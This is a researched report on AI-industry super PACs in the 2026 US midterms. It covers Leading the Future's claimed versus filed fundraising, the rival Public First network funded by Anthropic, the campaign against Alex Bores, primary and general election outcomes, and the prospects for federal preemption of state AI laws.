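Leading the Future kept its bipartisan plan and paid its Democratic and Republican affiliates equally in December. By the following spring it had endorsed several Democratic members of Congress, including Josh Gottheimer and Yvette Clarke, and faced the opposite complaint. A letter published by the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against big technology companies, urged those members to disavow the endorsements because "Donald Trump's biggest backers" were funding the group.

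Trump's allies announced an alternative to Leading the Future at the end of March 2026. Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) led by former White House deputy chief of staff Taylor Budowich, said it had $100 million to promote the president's AI agenda. Sacks endorsed it. Axios reported that the group would score lawmakers on their support for that agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help and whom to oppose. Leading the Future had also promised scorecards, but had not based them on loyalty to Trump's programme.

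Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* found no record of political spending by the new group almost three months after its announcement, and a video the group had posted on YouTube had 15 views. A spokesperson maintained that the reports of its planned spending were accurate. The lack of records meant that the group had stayed out of the primaries, but it did not prove that the $100 million was missing, because a 501(c)(4) can wait until its annual tax return to reveal what it has raised and spent.

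### Public First

Supporters of regulation responded with their own network. In November 2025, two former members of Congress, Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson and Utah Republican Chris Stewart, announced Public First, with a target of $50 million. According to a launch report carried by the Institute for Family Studies, they wanted to counter the tech industry's "$100 million spending blitz". They copied much of Leading the Future's structure, with a 501(c)(4) called Public First Action working alongside a bipartisan super PAC, one for Democrats (Jobs and Democracy) and one for Republicans (Defending Our Values).

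The founders called for transparency from AI companies and for safeguards. According to the blogger danieleth, in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, Stewart spoke of "meaningful oversight" and Carson of risks to "our children, jobs, national security, and humanity". The group also opposes federal preemption of state AI laws and supports export controls on advanced chips. Stricter controls would make it harder for China to catch up, so the group shares Leading the Future's concern about Chinese competition but favors a different policy response.

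danieleth expected the rivalry itself to help the cause of regulation. Two large super PACs on opposite sides would draw attention to the issue, more people would vote on it, and politicians would have to pay more attention to voters and less to donors. This depends on voters wanting regulation, as danieleth believed they did. It also explains why Public First Action wanted to make AI a standard campaign topic, as Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) reported. Fairshake had taken the opposite approach, with ads that seldom mentioned crypto.

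Carson also addressed the deterrent effect that MacKenzie had described. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) quotes a statement in which he promised that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards". Legislators who fear millions of dollars in attack ads have less reason to stay silent if another group will pay to defend them.

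Anthropic, which had opposed the moratorium, gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. The company later said the money could not pay for election ads, though such a gift can free up unrestricted donations for that purpose. By the end of February the group had raised nearly $50 million and increased its goal to $75 million, according to Axios, and Anthropic was still its only disclosed donor.

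Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that the bipartisan super PAC opposing Leading the Future raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter, including $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together contributed more than $2 million, so some OpenAI employees gave money to oppose a network that their company's president had helped to fund.

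Molly White, an independent researcher and critic of the tech industry, told NPR that the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic" (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). Her Citation Needed page *Public First* describes Anthropic as the Public First network's chief funder and notes that critics question the company's motives. Anthropic's known gift was only a quarter of the $80 million that Public First Action said it had raised by June. Like Build American AI, Public First Action does not have to name its donors, so the public cannot tell whether the rest came from Anthropic's investors and staff or from people with no stake in the company.

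## What became of the money and the plan by the November 2026 elections

Outsiders could begin to check Leading the Future's claim of more than $100 million in commitments only when the group filed its first FEC report on 30 January 2026.

### The $100 million in the filings

Leading the Future had $25.1 million on launch day, after a16z gave $25 million and Perplexity gave $100,000 three days earlier, on 22 August. Greg and Anna Brockman each gave $12.5 million on 12 September. Those four gifts account for all of the $50.1 million in contributions that the committee reported for 2025. Conway and Lonsdale gave to the affiliates instead. NOTUS found that Think Big reported $500,000 from Conway and American Mission reported $250,000 from Lonsdale's company.

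The filing also lists $12.5 million each under the names of Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. These amounts are the two founders' shares of the firm's $25 million, not additional money, though several news reports described them as personal donations.

According to the *New York Times*, a16z and the Brockmans had promised $50 million each. If so, each had paid half by the end of 2025. a16z paid the rest on 11 February 2026, as Leading the Future reported that April, but the Brockmans did not. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported on 1 October that Brockman had told OpenAI staff he had no plans to give another $25 million. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) drew on internal Slack messages and attributed the decision to pressure from OpenAI employees.

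| Contributor | Recipient | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| a16z | Leading the Future | $25 million | 22 August 2025 |
| Perplexity | Leading the Future | $100,000 | 22 August 2025 |
| Greg Brockman | Leading the Future | $12.5 million | 12 September 2025 |
| Anna Brockman | Leading the Future | $12.5 million | 12 September 2025 |
| Ron Conway | Think Big | $500,000 | 21 October 2025 |
| Lonsdale Enterprises | American Mission | $250,000 | Late 2025 |
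| a16z | Leading the Future | $25 million | 11 February 2026 |

These gifts total $75.85 million, about three-quarters of what the group announced. The shortfall is close to the $25 million that the Brockmans did not give.

The total also matches the $75.8 million that Citation Needed, Molly White's site, counted for the network's federal committees in July 2026. A later version of the count, in Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, is $80.8 million, but it appears to include $5 million that the lead committee passed to Think Big. Without that transfer, the sum is again about $75.8 million. The press release had predicted that other firms and individuals would join within weeks. If any did, they did not give the federal committees enough to change the total.

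### The larger totals

In January 2026, the network told NOTUS that its super PACs and nonprofits had together raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million left. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) added up the federal filings released the same day and found less than half as much raised.

| | Network's figure | Federal filings | Difference |
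|---|---|---|---|
| Raised in 2025 | $125 million | $50.8 million | $74.2 million |
| Held at the end of 2025 | $70 million | $49.6 million | $20.4 million |
| Implied spending | $55 million | $1.2 million | $53.8 million |

Part of the difference could be money in Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, or in state committees, which do not report to the FEC. But if the network had received $125 million, its nonprofit and state bodies would have had to spend almost $54 million in about four months, as the last row of the table shows. Their only large known project in that period was Build American AI's $10 million advertising campaign.

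The network more likely counted some promises as money raised. By April 2026 it had announced a total of more than $140 million, according to Axios. That is about $15 million more than in January, yet a16z alone had given $25 million in between. The simplest explanation is that the January figure already included at least part of a16z's second payment. If it included all of that payment and the Brockmans' expected $25 million, about $24 million would remain for the nonprofit and state bodies, close to the $20 million they would have held. Only a breakdown from the network could confirm this.

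The $140 million is therefore a running total as of spring 2026, not the size of the fund at launch.

Nobody outside the network can settle the matter, because the law requires nonprofits to disclose so little. According to NOTUS, a nonprofit may run "issue ads" that name a candidate and judge their record on AI. As long as the ads avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the group only has to tell the IRS once a year how much it raised in total.

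NOTUS also wrote that Leading the Future gave Build American AI $5 million. The filing shows $500,000, and the larger number probably comes from the two $5 million transfers to Think Big and American Mission.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future spent more opposing Alex Bores than it spent on any other candidate. Through Think Big, it spent $8.2 million against him in New York's 12th congressional district, which covers part of Manhattan. That was more than a fifth of the network's election spending.

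Bores had the better-funded side of the AI fight by any of the available estimates. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, put the pro-regulation groups' spending for Bores at $19 million. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, credited Public First with about $15 million. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, gave $21.3 million for the two networks together, which would leave Public First about $13 million. The estimates probably differ because Rogelberg included other groups.

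Bores lost the primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, a fellow state legislator, who won with 39% of the vote. Lasher had been the favourite and had $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg, so the result is poor evidence that the attack ads worked. It also did little for the network's policy aims, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, the law that led the network to target Bores, and supports a moratorium on new data centres. On election night he told both AI camps that he would not take his cues "from either of you".

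Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, argued that the attack had helped Bores. He told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Bores agreed that the money had drawn attention to AI as an issue. He was also helped by his allies, who spent at least $13 million.

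When asked about the result, Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took this restraint as a sign that the network knew it had not caused the defeat.

The network may have cared more about influencing other politicians than about this seat. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal. In this race, the two networks sent opposite signals. A legislator could conclude that sponsoring an AI safety bill brings $8 million in hostile advertising, but can also bring national fame and more than $8 million in support. That same week in Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia won his race for the state Senate after campaigning against AI super PACs. The White House had pressed him to drop his AI transparency bill.

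### Choosing members in the primaries

Apart from the fight over Bores, the network mostly tried to help friendly candidates win primaries in seats their party was likely to hold. This is a cheap way to influence Congress because few people vote in primaries, advertising can matter more than in a general election, and the party's nominee usually wins in a safe seat.

The method seemed to work at first. On 3 March 2026 Republicans backed by the network won two primaries in Texas and one in North Carolina. One of the Texas winners was Jessica Steinmann, a former Justice Department official. The network had spent $500,000 supporting her, and Trump had also endorsed her. Jesse Hunt, the group's spokesman, said the three would be "champions for innovation in Congress". Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) described the three as all but guaranteed to win their Republican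 seats.

In April the network promised another $1.5 million for three Republicans in reliably Republican districts in Georgia, Montana and Iowa, according to Fox News. All three had primary opponents, so the money might have affected the results. But Trump had already endorsed two of them, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the advertising from that of his support.

By early December, Citation Needed had counted $37.6 million in independent expenditures across 50 races, less than a third of the $125 million that the network had planned in March to spend on the midterms. The two figures may not cover the same kinds of spending, since the plan could have included the nonprofit's advertising.

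The network's spending favored Republicans, despite its promise of bipartisanship. It spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.6 million supporting Democrats. It also spent $8.2 million opposing Democrats, all or nearly all of it against Bores, and nothing opposing Republicans. In the second quarter of 2026 the lead committee had again given its two party affiliates equal sums, $10 million each, Axios reported. But Think Big used more than two-fifths of its money to attack one Democrat, while American Mission attacked no one. The Democrats the network supported included Ritchie Torres and Joseph Morelle of New York, with about $1 million each. Because the network opposed no Republicans, its threat against the industry's Republican critics went untested, even though Republican senators had helped defeat the moratorium.

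### The general election

The network cut back its spending after the primaries. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on general election races, while its committees reported $34 million in cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept. In total, it spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left.

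The Intercept compared FEC records with independent ratings of how close each race was. It found that, as of a week before the vote, AI super PACs had put only 5% of their direct election spending into contested general election races. That figure includes spending by both Leading the Future and Public First.

Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate money in politics, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public "despises the data center buildout". The election-day ballot results support this explanation, as voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 measures. But dislike of AI may not have decided many votes for Congress. A March poll for NBC News found that 57% of voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, yet Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, found that AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance,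 even after rising faster than any other.

The network may have spent money in safe seats simply to avoid a quarrel with the White House, which had already objected to its plan to help Democrats.

The network made one large exception in South Carolina, where it backed Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. It did so through American Mission and Building the Future, an affiliate set up late in the campaign to support candidates who favour data centres. Two days after the vote, Stan put the spending at $4.8 million, and Citation Needed later put it at $5.2 million. Graham lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline".

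Laurie Buckhout, one of the three winners from March, also lost. The network had spent $509,000 to help her win the Republican primary in North Carolina's 1st district. In the general election, a pro-regulation group, Guardrails Alliance, spent $612,000 against her, and the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis, kept a seat that Axios had considered safely Republican. In Montana's 1st district, where American Mission had spent about $590,000 on the Republican Aaron Flint, the race was still too close to call the next morning.

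### Rival accounts of the results

White (2026) gave the harshest verdict in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. The side backed by crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result by the morning of 4 November. In those twelve races, the groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

Those totals reflect crypto groups' spending more than Leading the Future's. More than $64 million went to one Ohio race, where crypto groups tried to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate. Of the nine losses on White's list, only South Carolina had substantial money from Leading the Future. The others involved crypto groups, Public First or a conservative AI group called Alliance for a Better Future.

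Even so, Brown's victory hurt the AI network, because his 2024 defeat had been the most persuasive example of the model it copied. Politicians who had seen his loss as a warning could now see that a candidate can survive the most the crypto industry has ever spent on one race.

White also objects to how these groups measure success. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), she describes a "back the winners" strategy, in which a super PAC gives fairly small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win, partly to reward loyalty and partly to raise its win rate. Fairshake's spokesman pointed to 86 wins in 93 races. White found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races where they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

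Such defeats do little to undermine Leading the Future's stated goal. In July, Hunt told Axios that its resources would let it keep "building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". By that measure, a friendly member from a safe seat is as useful as one from a swing district, and may stay in Congress longer. This is a reasonable way to judge a lobby, and White's criticism does not fully address it. But the network can take credit for a member only if its money helped that person win, which is plausible in an open primary and much less so for an incumbent with no serious opponent. Kovacevich noted that AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who usually win anyway.

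Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But it had losses too, since most of the Republicans backed by either AI network in the closest races were defeated. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reported that Democrats won control of Congress, with anger over data centres helping in some important races. Because it was a good year for Democrats, the Republican defeats are weak evidence of how well either network's spending worked. OpenAI's Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

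### Payments through new companies

The network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to The Intercept's analysis as summarised by Bot Mutiny. A watchdog group alleged that this broke the FEC's disclosure rules. The sum is large compared with the $37.6 million in election spending that Citation Needed recorded for the whole cycle. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

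### Preemption after the midterms

The network was still asking for a federal override of state AI laws when the elections ended. Two attempts in Congress to limit those laws had failed in 2025 because of bipartisan opposition, according to NOTUS. In 2026 the Trump administration pressured individual states instead, as it did with Fiefia's bill in Utah.

Because Democrats won, any preemption bill from January 2027 will need the consent of Democratic leaders as well as Trump's signature. Republicans will no longer be able to use the party-line budget process, as they tried to do for the moratorium. Kovacevich expected a Democratic Congress to work on bipartisan AI legislation whatever the super PACs did. Such a bill could override state laws, but Democrats would probably demand substantial federal rules in return.

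Rogelberg suggested that a slow Congress favours Leading the Future, while a patchwork of state laws favours Anthropic and Public First. The first claim is doubtful because, although delay holds off strict federal rules, it also leaves the RAISE Act, California's SB 53 and other state laws in force.
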